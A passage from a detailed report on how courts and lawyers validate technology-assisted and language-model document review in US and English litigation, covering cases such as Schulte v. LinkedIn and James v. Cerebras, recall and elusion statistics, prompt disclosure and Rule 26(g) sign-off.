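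Kim's reasoning about recall is weaker. The plaintiffs had argued that search terms would remove relevant emails before the better tool could find them. Kim answered that the collection had low richness, since less than 15% of its nine million pages matched the terms. But that percentage measures only how much the terms selected, and it would be the same whether the remaining pages contained no responsive emails or thousands. Only a sample of the excluded emails could show which was true. The plaintiffs had little basis to complain, however, because they had written the terms.

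Under the *Rio Tinto* protocol, a company that culled documents with search terms had to disclose the terms and the number of documents removed, read a random sample of the removed documents, and produce any responsive ones it found. *Model Protocol of ESI*, a set of guidelines for practitioners, likewise treats culling as a separate step that needs its own validation.

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

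Gilbert (2018) ordered the most detailed check in any of these cases in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a price-fixing case against chicken producers. Maura Grossman, whom the court had appointed as special master to help manage discovery, also signed the order. The order applied the same kind of test to TAR and manual review, in keeping with Peck's view that neither should face a higher standard.

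Once a party believed it had found substantially all the responsive documents, it had to divide the reviewed collection into groups (three if it used TAR) and draw a random sample from each. The table gives the sample sizes from the order, and the other columns show the calculation for a hypothetical review of a million documents.

| Group | Sample size | Documents in the group | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive documents |
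|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled responsive by the review | 500 | 100,000 | 450 | 90,000 |
| Read and labelled non-responsive by a person | 500 | 150,000 | 25 | 7,500 |
| Excluded by TAR without human review | 2,000 | 750,000 | 40 | 15,000 |

If people had read every document, there was no third group and the second sample grew to 2,500, so the total was 3,000 documents either way. The first group included privileged documents but not attachments produced only because they belonged to a responsive email.

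The party then mixed the samples and removed any sign of where each document came from or how the review had labelled it. A lawyer who knew the case and the document requests labelled all 3,000 documents. This lawyer could have worked on the original review, as long as the labelling was blind.

To estimate the responsive documents in each group, the party multiplied the size of the group by the responsive share of its sample. The recall formula was:

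Recall = responsive documents found ÷ (found + wrongly rejected by people + left unread)

In the invented review, this is 90,000 ÷ (90,000 + 7,500 + 15,000), or 80%. Gilbert did not require a margin of error, which here would be about plus or minus four percentage points.

The second group consists of documents that reviewers had read and rejected, which the human team's own check in the opioid test left out. Under this protocol, a lawyer who knew the case would have relabelled 500 of these documents without seeing the earlier labels.

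Along with the percentage, the requesting party received a list of all 3,000 documents with the expert's labels, and a copy of every responsive, unprivileged document in the sample that the review had missed. In the example, that would be up to 65 documents, which its lawyers could read to judge whether the review had missed important evidence or only documents that repeated what it had found. If the two sides could not agree on whether the review was substantially complete, the special master would decide, subject to the court's review.

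The protocol has one large gap, because it covers only documents that remained after culling and "assumes that the completeness or adequacy of the Collection has already been established". If search terms had kept only 75% of the responsive documents, the 80% in the example would really be 60%. Another part of the order reduced this risk by letting the requesting party propose a limited number of people whose emails would go to TAR without first being filtered by search terms. Grossman and Cormack's later design closes the gap by separately sampling the documents that search terms removed.

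### Approval in England and Ireland

English courts first considered predictive coding in *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd* (Matthews, 2016), a claim worth tens of millions of pounds against a company's former directors. Backup tapes held more than 17.6 million files, or about 3.1 million without duplicates. The parties had agreed to use predictive coding but wanted the court's approval because no English judgment had considered it.

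They planned to have one senior lawyer label 1,600 to 1,800 documents to train the software. Reviewers would then check samples of the documents it had classified, without knowing its decisions. A senior reviewer would examine each disagreement and feed valid corrections back into the software, until the number of corrections fell to an agreed level.

Master Paul Matthews, a High Court judge who dealt with procedure, gave ten reasons for approving the plan. The English rules did not prohibit it, and software would apply one senior lawyer's judgment more consistently than dozens of junior reviewers could. Using the software would also cost between about £182,000 and £469,000 plus monthly hosting fees, compared with at least several million pounds for a manual review. The trial was more than a year away, which left time to try another method if this one failed.

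Matthews relied on evidence of the software's accuracy that American and Irish judges had already cited. The Irish High Court had approved predictive coding in 2015 over one side's opposition, on condition that the process was transparent enough. It had considered *Da Silva Moore* and, like Peck, cited Grossman and Cormack. Because courts in the three countries relied on much of the same research, their agreement adds little independent evidence that the software was accurate.

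In May 2016 another English court approved predictive coding over one party's objection, according to Mondaq's *Acceptance of predictive coding in the UK continues to grow*. After *Hyles*, the British commentator Chris Dale argued that an English court would have ordered the city to use TAR. English judges have more say over the search, since in *Pyrrho* the court was to settle any dispute about the scope of the search before it began.

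### Recall targets and disclosure

None of these decisions set a minimum recall. In *Da Silva Moore*, Peck waited for the results before deciding when the review could stop, and four years later Practical Law (2016) still listed the recall threshold as an unsettled question. The *Broiler Chicken* order describes a recall estimate of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but adds that the estimate does not by itself prove a review adequate or inadequate. The number and nature of the missed documents also count.

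This flexibility is sensible because recall doesn't measure how important each document is. But a producing party cannot know in advance what will satisfy a judge, and a requesting party has no recall figure to which it can hold the producing party.

Judges also disagreed about what a party must disclose. In a 2012 case that Peck describes in *Rio Tinto*, Judge Denise Cote gave the plaintiff full access to the unprivileged training documents, including the non-responsive ones. In August 2013 the Biomet plaintiffs asked which of the documents they had already received had been used to train the software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana found that it had no power to make Biomet answer, because the discovery rules entitled the plaintiffs to relevant documents but not to an account of how Biomet had used them. Judge Miller still urged the company to reconsider, and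 warned that unexplained secrecy can make a judge wonder what a party is hiding.

Peck came to think that training documents mattered less, because the first examples have little lasting influence in active learning. The requesting party would learn more from a recall estimate at the end, a sample of the rejected documents and any visible gaps in the production. But parties had no settled duty to provide the estimate or the sample either. In *Livingston*, Kim found it sufficient that the city had named its software and explained how it would validate the results, and did not order the city to hand over the results.

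The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023), which covers decisions up to the end of 2022, finds no general requirement to disclose the use of TAR or how it works. Courts have ordered disclosure in response to deficient productions or misconduct. A requesting party that wanted recall figures therefore did best to have their disclosure written into the ESI protocol before the review began, as the parties in *Rio Tinto* had done.

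## How courts have treated language-model review since 2025

American judges have so far applied the rules they developed for older review software to language models. Only one published federal decision appears to have involved a review in which a model made the final decision on whether each document was responsive. In that case, *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026), the judge let the review go ahead and did not require LinkedIn to disclose any accuracy figures. A week later, in *James v. Cerebras*, another judge in the same district signed an agreement between the parties that requires those figures and much more.

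### Schulte v. LinkedIn

Kevin Schulte and two others sued LinkedIn in January 2022, alleging that it monopolised professional social networking and overcharged its Premium subscribers. In 2023, the parties negotiated an ESI protocol, which sets the rules for searching and exchanging electronic documents. It requires a party to tell the other side if it intends to use technology-assisted review (TAR) to filter out non-responsive documents. The protocol did not cover language models, and Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) notes that nobody tried to amend it.

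ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* reports that on May 15, 2026, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs a list of 25 search strings and said it would run aiR on the matching documents. Eight days later the plaintiffs asked for more detail. LinkedIn answered that it had used no training set, that aiR was making the final responsiveness calls, and that people were checking samples from each category of aiR's results. The review population was 204,444 documents.

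The plaintiffs then asked the court to bar LinkedIn from culling documents with search strings before the aiR review, to make the company run aiR on all of its 19 custodians' files, and to order it to disclose figures on aiR's performance. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests in an order signed on June 30, 2026.

The plaintiffs argued that culling documents with the strings "artificially reduce[d]" the number aiR would review and could remove responsive ones. Beeler replied that they had not shown any of the 25 strings to be too narrow, and had not objected when LinkedIn disclosed them. She cited *Biomet* and *Livingston*, two of the earlier TAR decisions, as authority that culling before a software review can be reasonable and proportionate. But she ordered both sides to discuss the strings within 21 days, and allowed the plaintiffs to return to court if the sides could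 not agree on changes.

The request to run aiR on everything failed because of cost. According to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026), which quotes the order at length, two custodians had about 800 gigabytes of files, and all 19 together would have had several terabytes. Beeler expected significant costs for processing, hosting and human review.

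These reasons are sound, but they do not show that the strings kept most of the responsive documents. In *Biomet*, the keywords probably kept only about 61% of the responsive documents. The LinkedIn plaintiffs could not see which documents the strings had excluded, even though they could read the strings.

They might have done better to ask for a random sample of the excluded documents. A lawyer reading 40 to 70 documents an hour could label 1,600 in about 23 to 40 hours, and LinkedIn would not have had to put terabytes of data through aiR. The sample could also have provided the evidence Beeler found missing about the strings.

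Beeler refused the plaintiffs' last request, which was for elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking aiR's predictions, for two reasons. She held that LinkedIn had done more than the protocol required, because aiR was "a form of Technology Assisted Review" and the company had disclosed it and answered follow-up questions. She also treated the request as discovery on discovery, a demand for information about how the other side searched rather than for the documents themselves. Following *Taylor v. Google*, a 2024 decision from the same district, she required the plaintiffs to identify a specific deficiency in the production, but they had pointed only to the size of the review population.

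Beeler was right that 204,444 documents is neither obviously too many nor too few. The elusion estimate alone might not have helped the plaintiffs much, because they would also have needed to know how many responsive documents the review had found.

### The final calls that nobody challenged

None of the three requests challenged LinkedIn's use of aiR for the final responsiveness decisions. Beeler therefore did not have to rule on whether a party may use it this way over its opponent's objection, or on how accurate aiR was.

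Andrew Peck, the retired judge who first approved TAR, sees the order as an extension of that ruling. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, written for the law firm DLA Piper, Peck (2026) calls *Schulte* the first federal decision to accept a generative model's final calls, but notes that neither the plaintiffs nor the court questioned them. The court therefore accepted them only in the sense that Beeler let the plan proceed. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, write more precisely that the court "did not declare that it was approving the use of AI".

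In earlier cases such as *Da Silva Moore*, software also determined which documents went unread, but lawyers were still to read the ones it ranked highest. In LinkedIn's review, the model also determined which documents were responsive, so people had no general chance to remove irrelevant ones at that stage, though a further review for privilege may still follow.

*Schulte* does not bind other courts, and another judge could reach a different result on different evidence. A party objecting to a model's final decisions might cite the opioid test, in which about seven in ten of the documents aiR selected were non-responsive. The producing party could respond that, in the same test, aiR found more of the responsive documents than the human team did.

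In Britain, the Competition Appeal Tribunal has been more cautious about the role of language models. In December 2025, in *Gormsen v. Meta*, a competition claim against the owner of Facebook, it declined either to require or to forbid AI-assisted review. ComplexDiscovery reports that the tribunal considered the technology neither experimental nor generally inappropriate where it assists human reviewers under rigorous checks, but doubted that language-model tools could cope with a case of that complexity.

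### Uber and the 300 training documents

On July 2, 2026, two days after Beeler signed her order, another magistrate judge in the Northern District of California gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) some of the evidence it wanted in its lawsuit against Uber. Uber had produced about 18,000 documents and described its production as 25% complete. The FTC calculated that the total would be about 72,000, which it called "shockingly low". Uber replied that its 25% estimate left out Slack messages and that it would probably produce about 156,000 documents.

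Uber was using conventional TAR, not a language model, and its reviewers trained the software with their own labels. About 10% of the documents were responsive according to those labels. Uber attributed the low rate to broad search terms, while the FTC suspected that the reviewers were interpreting its requests too narrowly.

eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Uber to produce a random sample of 300 unprivileged documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive in the first training set. Hixson wrote that there was "no real way to answer" the question before him "without data". The FTC had also asked him to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%, but he refused because the production was due in 11 days.

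A sample of 300 can help estimate what share of the responsive documents the reviewers recognised. If 15 of the 300 (5%) turned out to be responsive, and reviewers had labelled 10% of the training set responsive, all correctly, they would have found 10 responsive documents in every 100 and missed 4.5 (5% of the other 90). That means they would have recognised only about 69% of the responsive documents. If none of the 300 were responsive, the rule of three would put the error rate at no more than about 1%, and the reviewers would have recognised at least 92%. Neither result would show how many responsive documents the trained software missed.

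Uber also argued that the training documents were work product because they would reveal its lawyers' thinking. Hixson answered that the responsive documents would then be work product for the same reason, and no review would lead to a production. He added that *Winfield v. City of New York*, a 2017 case Uber had cited in support, had ended with an order to produce 300 documents.

Hixson and Beeler treated the requesting party's lack of information differently. Beeler would not order any disclosure without a specific deficiency, while Hixson ordered disclosure to find out whether there was one. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, link the result in *Schulte* to the parties' protocol, which specified what they had to disclose. They think courts may decide differently where no protocol settles the matter.

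A language-model review has no training set to sample, so the closest equivalent would be a sample of the documents the model labelled non-responsive. This would test the model's decisions directly. Hixson chose the first training set partly because the software's final output would not be ready before the production deadline. A language model can label a whole collection in one run, so a party could often provide this sample much earlier.

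### The rules agreed in James v. Cerebras

In *James v. Cerebras*, authors accuse the chip company Cerebras Systems of training its Cerebras-GPT models on pirated books. Magistrate Judge Robert Illman approved the parties' protocol for electronically stored information (ESI) in early July 2026. It has separate rules for search terms, technology-assisted review and "AI responsiveness review". Kelly Twigger, a discovery lawyer who runs Minerva26, which sells a database of discovery rulings, writes in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* that it is the first agreed protocol she has seen that treats generative AI as a separate category.

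According to Twigger and to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), a party that uses AI to decide what to produce must disclose:

- the identity, version and hosting environment of each model;
- any culling before the AI review, the file types it left out, and how the party reviewed those files instead;
- every prompt, and a marked-up copy of any change within three business days;
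- how the system scored the documents, and how many fell into each category;
- the richness, recall, precision and elusion that it measured.

The party must also keep logs of changes to its prompts, have people confirm the privilege calls, and check for hallucinations and misclassified documents. It may withhold a proprietary prompt, but it must log the prompt and let the other side's lawyers inspect it.

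These terms would reveal several problems that a requesting party normally cannot see. For example, if a vendor updated its model halfway through the review, the requesting party would learn that two versions had labelled the documents. It would also learn about spreadsheets and scanned files that the model could not process.

The protocol also requires a party that wants to cull documents with search terms before TAR or an AI review to announce this in advance and compare the number of matching documents with and without the combination. The requesting party may then sample what the combined methods excluded. The LinkedIn plaintiffs had no such right under their protocol.

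Twigger says that she would never have agreed to these terms and that the federal rules do not require them. Cerebras's law firm, Keker, Van Nest & Peters, also defends OpenAI in similar copyright cases. Her best guess is that, after expensive disputes in those cases, the firm may have decided that detailed rules at the start would cost less than arguing over each question later.

Illman had seen such a dispute in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* in July 2024. According to the law firm Sidley, the parties disagreed over whether to check a search by recall or by elusion. The plaintiffs proposed 98% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, which by the standard formula requires a sample of about 3,400 documents. The defendants proposed 95% confidence with a margin of five points, which requires 385. The *Cerebras* protocol combines the defendants' 95% confidence with the plaintiffs'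 two-point margin, which requires about 2,400.

Illman's order setting separate rules for AI is consistent with Beeler's order treating aiR as TAR, although Minerva26 describes the two judges as having opposite instincts. Illman was approving an agreement, while Beeler was deciding whether an older agreement required more than it said. Nothing in *Cerebras* suggests that Illman would have imposed the same terms on a party that objected.

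### What a 3% limit on elusion allows

The limit on elusion is the figure most likely to reappear in other protocols, since it is short and sounds strict. Exterro's *When AI and Hyperlinks Meet Discovery* quotes the *Cerebras* protocol as stating that elusion "shall not exceed 3%". If elusion exceeds that limit, Twigger explains, the parties must confer and the producing party must take corrective measures. The sample used to measure elusion comes from the documents that the AI excluded as non-responsive. It does not include documents that search terms removed earlier, for which the protocol has a separate test, or files that never went to the model.

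A review can meet this limit and still miss most of the responsive documents. Suppose a collection contains 100,000 documents, of which 4,000 are responsive, and the model selects 3,000 and discards the other 97,000. If 3% of the discarded documents are responsive, which the limit allows, the review has missed 2,910 responsive documents and found only 1,090, a recall of 27%.

The table shows how the effect of the same limit depends on richness. Each row describes a review of 100,000 documents whose elusion is exactly 3%.

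| Richness | Responsive documents | Discard set | Responsive documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 | 0% |
| 4% | 4,000 | 97,000 | 2,910 | 27% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 88,000 | 2,640 | 74% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 75,000 | 2,250 | 89% |

At 3% richness, a party could discard the whole collection and still comply with the limit, while at 20% the limit is fairly demanding. A party that agrees to the limit before anyone has measured the richness therefore does not know how strict it will be.

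For example, the human team in the opioid test had an elusion of 2.95%, so it would have passed, although it had found only 64% of the responsive documents.

A larger sample would measure elusion more precisely, but it would not change how many responsive documents the limit allows a party to miss. A sample of 2,400 documents lets the parties estimate an elusion of 3% to within about 0.7 percentage points, which is precise enough to enforce the limit.

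The *Cerebras* protocol has a partial safeguard, because the producing party must also report richness and recall. The authors would see the 27% and could take it to Illman as evidence of a specific deficiency. But according to Twigger, only elusion triggers the duty to correct the review, so the authors might have to argue that a review within the agreed limit was still inadequate.

Setting the limit on recall, or on recall and precision together, would be simpler. The protocol in *EEOC v. Tesla* uses recall, precision and F-score. The review in the example would have 27% recall, 36% precision and an F1 score of 0.31, which are poor results. A recall requirement needs a larger sample when richness is low, which may be why producing parties prefer elusion.

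### Who should have to disclose accuracy figures

Requesting parties object that the test in *Schulte* is nearly circular. They must show a gap in the production to get the accuracy figures, which are themselves the most direct evidence of a gap. ComplexDiscovery notes that only the producing party holds the data needed to measure elusion. It suggests that requesting parties compare the production with other sources and look for missing custodians and incomplete email threads.

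How well this works depends on the case. In the price-fixing example, the sales manager's emails to a competitor would also be in the competitor's mailboxes. If the competitor produced one and the manager's company did not, the plaintiffs would have a specific deficiency to show the judge. But an email between two employees of the same company might exist only in that company's files. If a gap in the instructions caused the model to miss all forty internal emails about "the usual arrangement", the plaintiffs might find no incomplete email thread to show the judge.

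Producing parties answer that they know their own files best and that every inquiry into their methods costs money without producing evidence about the dispute. Toal and colleagues, of the law firm Paul, Weiss, argue that opening a process to inspection should require evidence that responsive material is missing, not just general unease. Davies, Wenzel and Guruli (2026), in *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools*, likewise welcome *Schulte* as guidance for disputes over these tools.

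The argument about cost has some merit. At 40 to 70 documents an hour, a lawyer would need about 34 to 60 hours to label a sample of 2,400, and disclosing recall may lead to a new dispute over whether it is high enough. But LinkedIn's reviewers were already checking samples of aiR's results, and a party that has done such work can disclose its findings at almost no cost.

A recall estimate reveals little about a lawyer's thinking, because it only measures how many of the responsive documents the review found. Releasing the sampled documents is more intrusive, because some will be irrelevant and commercially sensitive, although Hixson thought it was reasonable to release 300 of them to test Uber's labels. The strongest case is therefore for a general rule that requires disclosure of recall, its margin of error and a description of the documents sampled.

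Minerva26 advises negotiating for disclosure at the start, because a court will not order it later. That is a fair reading of *Schulte*, but a requesting party doesn't always need its opponent's consent. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2025), another case in the same district, the parties could not agree on an ESI protocol, and the defendants' draft did not address validation. EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific* (2025) quotes the court's view that a protocol should "meaningfully address validation procedures". Judges may thus be more willing to include accuracy checks when they are settling the rules before a review than when one side asks to add them afterwards.

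Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) observes that the requirement to show a specific deficiency applies regardless of the review technology. This is consistent with Peck's old principle that courts should not hold software to a higher standard than people, but the principle does not explain why a court should ask for so little evidence about either. The *Broiler Chicken* order also treated software and human review alike, but it required each party to disclose the results of a blind sample.

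### Whether instructions to a model are work product

No published ruling appears to have decided whether a party must disclose the prompts it gave a model for a responsiveness review. Berman and colleagues compare these prompts to the manuals that lawyers write for contract reviewers, which are work product that the other side generally cannot obtain. They advise lawyers to write the prompts themselves and label them as work product, but regard the question as open.

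Judges have ruled on prompts that people wrote for purposes other than document review. Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege and Discovery* (2026) recounts that in a copyright case in May 2025, a federal court in California protected both the prompts lawyers had written to investigate Anthropic's chatbot and the chatbot's answers. The courts in *Warner* and *Morgan* extended work-product protection to people representing themselves, but the court in *Heppner* denied it to a defendant who had acted without his lawyers.

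A party can also lose the protection through its witnesses. Cox (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking*, describes a copyright case in which lawyer-drafted prompts stayed protected as long as no testifying witness used them. The court ordered the party to produce other prompts that lawyers had given to investigators or client witnesses, because the testimony had waived protection. A company that calls a witness to explain how well its review worked could face a similar argument about its instructions to the model.

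Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) suggests that protection depends less on the technology than on who wrote the prompts and why. Review instructions do not clearly pass or fail this test. Lawyers write them for a lawsuit, which favours protection, but use them to decide what the other side receives, whereas the lawyers in the Anthropic case were gathering their own evidence. Twigger draws the same distinction, although she adds that lawyers have always treated how they select documents as protected.

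As a compromise, a judge could protect the part of the instructions that summarizes the case, which may show what the lawyers consider significant, and order disclosure of the relevance criteria, perhaps with examples removed. In the price-fixing case, the plaintiffs would then learn whether the company had told the model to look only for explicit agreements on price. They could object to that definition before the model applied it to every document.

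Such an order would still reveal how the company's lawyers interpret the requests. But the two sides often have to discuss that anyway, and a dispute about what a request covers is easier to settle before the review than after.

Berman and colleagues also ask whether courts will order disclosure of the scores and explanations that a model produces for each document. The scores could help a requesting party choose which documents to sample, such as those just below the cut-off. The explanations could suggest that the model misread the instructions, though they may not reflect how it arrived at a label.

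### The order on an expert's prompts

The clearest ruling requiring disclosure of prompts concerns an expert witness. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell companies in Connecticut over a fuel terminal in New Haven. One of its experts, the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes, testified that she had used AI "as a sieve" to find documents that might be relevant to a question. Her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter documents for her.

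On May 18, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered CLF to disclose any prompts that Oreskes and her team had used to produce her report, or swear that none existed. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) calls this apparently the first federal decision of its kind. CLF had argued that it had nothing more to disclose because its expert had used "search terms", not prompts. According to the law firm Dechert, Farrish rejected the argument because Kaurov had used the word "prompts" in a sworn declaration.

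CLF objected, and the district court put the order on hold. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in full in November 2026. Farrish had treated the prompts as part of the expert's methodology, which an opponent may examine. Oliver also relied on the Federal Rules, which require an expert's report to state the basis for the expert's opinions. He held that prompts used to choose which documents an expert reads are part of that basis.

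The reasoning makes sense for an expert whose conclusions depend on a selection of documents. If the prompts were written to find only documents that supported one side, Oreskes might never have seen the others. Her report could then describe every cited document accurately and still be misleading about the whole collection, like the chronology that left out the sales manager's March 3 email.

The duty Oliver applied, to state the basis for an opinion, covers expert reports. Lawyers who use a model to answer an ordinary document request have no such duty, so his decision does not entitle the requesting party to their instructions to the model. A harder case would arise if lawyers ran a language-model review and gave their expert only the documents the model selected. Their opponent could argue that the lawyers' instructions had become part of the basis for the expert's opinions, and the lawyers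 could reply that the instructions were their work product.

CLF has until December 18, 2026 to comply. It told Shell in August 2025 that the team had not stored its experimental prompts, so it may be unable to produce a complete set.

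## How human sign-off is organised

In an American federal case, a lawyer must sign every response to a document request, whether people or a model labelled the documents. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(g) defines what the signature certifies. It does not set how many documents people must read first, so lawyers who use a language model have to decide which checks justify signing.

### What the signature certifies

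*Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* requires at least one lawyer in the case to sign each discovery response in their own name. A party without a lawyer signs personally. The signer certifies that, to the best of their belief after a reasonable inquiry, the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose such as delay, and is not unreasonable given the needs of the case.

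For the basic information that parties must exchange without being asked, the rule requires the signer to certify that the disclosure is "complete and correct". That requirement does not apply to responses to document requests, so a lawyer can sign for a review with 85% recall without making a false certification, as long as the search was reasonable and the response doesn't claim to be complete.

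According to the drafting committee's 1983 note on Rule 26(g), reprinted in the U.S. Code (2011), the lawyer's signature certifies a reasonable effort to ensure that the client has provided all the responsive documents available to it. The standard is objective, so a lawyer's sincere trust in a tool is not enough. The lawyer may rely on statements from the client and from other lawyers in the case when appropriate in the circumstances.

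ComplexDiscovery points out that the rule has never required lawyers to read every document. When nobody reads most of the collection, lawyers have to make the reasonable inquiry by writing sound instructions, sampling the results and keeping records. Cameron adds that lawyers cannot meet the duty with a figure that a tool generates about its own work.

If a certification breaks the rule without substantial justification, the judge must sanction the signer, the client or both. The judge chooses the sanction, which may include paying the other side's expenses and legal fees. Carlton Fields' *The Role of Rule 26(g) in E-Discovery* describes the *Branhaven* case, in which a plaintiff's lawyer signed a response offering to produce documents before the plaintiff had access to its email servers. The court ordered the plaintiff and its lawyers, jointly, to pay the defendants' costs of processing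 the late documents and their legal fees for raising the violation.

*Branhaven* was an easy case because the lawyer had signed before anyone had searched. A case in which a lawyer ran a language model and checked its output badly would be harder. In January 2026, *Guardrails Before Greenlights* in LegalTech News listed how lawyers must document human oversight among the questions courts had not answered. *Schulte v. LinkedIn* did not settle it either, because nobody in that dispute sought sanctions over a certification.

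The certification covers what the lawyer knew at the time of signing. A separate part of Rule 26 requires a party to correct a response that it later learns is materially incomplete. If a sample taken after production reveals a group of missed documents, the party may have to produce them even though the original certification was sound.

### Competence and supervision

Lawyers also have professional duties that apply outside litigation. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct, which bind lawyers only in the versions their states adopt. Rule 1.1 requires competence, Rule 5.1 covers supervising other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers supervising staff and outside helpers.

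The ABA applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion, summarised in Vaquill AI's *ABA Formal Opinion 512 (2024)*, is guidance and not a binding rule. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and cannot do. Supervisors must set clear policies, train staff and make reasonable efforts to see that people comply. These duties extend to outside AI providers.

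The opinion sets no fixed amount of checking, because the right amount depends on the tool and the task. In its closest example to document review, a lawyer tests a contract-summarising tool on a small set of contracts and finds the summaries accurate. The lawyer may then not have to read all the remaining contracts. This example gives only limited support for sampling in document review, because a lawyer may notice an error while using a summary, whereas nobody on the producing side ordinarily reopens a discarded document.

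Opinion 512 also suggests that lawyers may need to check less when they have good prior experience with a tool. An article in the National Law Review calls this inconsistent, because the opinion describes the technology as changing rapidly. The criticism is fair for document review, where a model update or new instructions can change the labels. Ahmadia and colleagues advise lawyers to consider repeating their checks if the model, the instructions or the document population changes substantially. Past experience is a good reason to choose a tool, but the lawyer still has to test it on the documents in the case.

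States have since added their own rules and guidance. Colorado's Supreme Court amended its conduct rules in January 2026. Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* quotes a new provision under which lawyers may be accountable for violations that result from technology they use "directly or indirectly". A firm may therefore still be accountable if it hires a vendor to run the model. North Carolina's 2024 opinion compares delegating substantive tasks to AI with outsourcing, which requires the client's informed consent in advance. A firm there should consider asking for that consent before letting a model make final responsiveness decisions.

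After a request from the California Supreme Court, State Bar of California staff proposed updated guidance that covers AI agents (*Agenda Item 6.3*), and the bar's trustees approved it in May 2026. The bar has also proposed amendments to six conduct rules, including those on competence and supervision. Morris (2026) writes in a public comment that a June revision materially improved the amendments. Comments closed on August 6 (State Bar of California, *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

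A separate California statute, SB 574, takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Vaquill AI, it requires lawyers to verify AI output and to disclose their use of generative AI in documents they submit to a court. Parties normally send productions to each other rather than to the court, so the disclosure requirement may have little effect on document review.

In England and Wales, Practice Direction 57AD governs disclosure in the Business and Property Courts, which hear large commercial disputes. Cameron treats its requirements of reasonableness and proportionality as the English counterpart to Rule 26(g). Parties must search responsibly and conscientiously, and their lawyers must satisfy themselves that privilege claims are proper. But in the disclosure certificate the party makes its own statement about its search, whereas an American lawyer certifies a belief formed after an inquiry.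 An English company therefore needs someone on its own side who understands how the model sorted its documents.

### The human checks in order

Ahmadia and colleagues distinguish between preventing errors before a review, correcting them during it, and validation, which measures the outcome afterwards. They recommend writing a validation plan before the review begins. It should list the targets, the people who will label the sample and the results that would require more work. One page may be enough for a simple case.

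First, a lawyer who knows the case approves the instructions, after the trial runs and before the full run. This lawyer should compare the instructions with the other side's requests line by line, because trial documents may not reveal that the instructions leave out a category. In the price-fixing example, a request might cover all communications about competitors' prices while the instructions mention only communications *with* competitors. The approval should identify the exact version of the instructions, so that nobody can later change the wording without a new approval.

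After the full run, reviewers sample documents from each score category, as LinkedIn's reviewers were doing with aiR's results. They look for non-responsive documents with high scores and responsive documents with low ones. Ahmadia and colleagues also advise them to read some of the model's rationales, because a correct label based on a wrong fact may signal a problem that affects other documents.

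The error rates in these samples can be misleading if the categories differ in size. Suppose reviewers find 30 wrong labels among 200 documents labelled responsive, and 2 among 200 labelled non-responsive. The error rates are 15% and 1%, but if the categories contain 6,000 and 90,000 documents, each has about 900 wrong labels. The estimate for the larger category is also very imprecise, because it is based on only two errors. The true number of missed documents could plausibly be between about 110 and 3,200. These samples help reviewers find and correct errors, but they are too small to replace a final measurement of recall.

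People then review borderline documents, documents that may be privileged, files the model could not process, and documents that returned errors. Arnold & Porter advises fuller human review of the categories between "privileged" and "not privileged". The firm regards this review as part of the supervising lawyer's professional responsibility for the tool's decisions.

Once the team has finished its corrections, senior lawyers who were not involved in the review label a random sample of documents without seeing the earlier labels. Ahmadia and colleagues use this arrangement in their example of a million-document review. The *Broiler Chicken* order was less strict and let a lawyer from the original review label the sample. An outsider has no earlier decisions to defend but may know less about the case. The team should brief outsiders from the document requests and the pleadings. If it gives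 them only the model's instructions, they may repeat any mistake in those instructions, and the sample will then make the review look better than it is.

Finally, one named lawyer signs. Rule 26(g) allows more than one signature, but if several lawyers share the task, each may assume that another has checked the results. The signer does not need to have written the instructions or labelled the sample, but does need to read the results, ask about anything that looks wrong and have the authority to delay the response. ComplexDiscovery warns that lawyers who cannot explain the choices behind a review will find their certification hard to defend.

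### What people see in three arrangements

Review teams can have people read every document, only the documents the model flags as responsive, or only samples. These arrangements differ in cost and in which errors people can correct.

Suppose a collection contains 100,000 documents, of which 5,000 are responsive. The model flags 8,500 documents, of which 4,250 are responsive, so it misses 750. Suppose also that reviewers read 50 documents an hour and recognise 80% of the responsive ones they read. In the samples-only arrangement, they read 500 of the flagged documents and 2,000 of the discarded ones.

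| What people read | Documents read | Hours | Recall | Errors people can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every document | 100,000 | 2,000 | 80% | Missed documents and wrongly flagged ones |
| Flagged documents only | 8,500 | 170 | 68% | Wrongly flagged documents |
| Samples only | 2,500 | 50 | 85% | Errors in the samples, and wider patterns if the team reruns the model |

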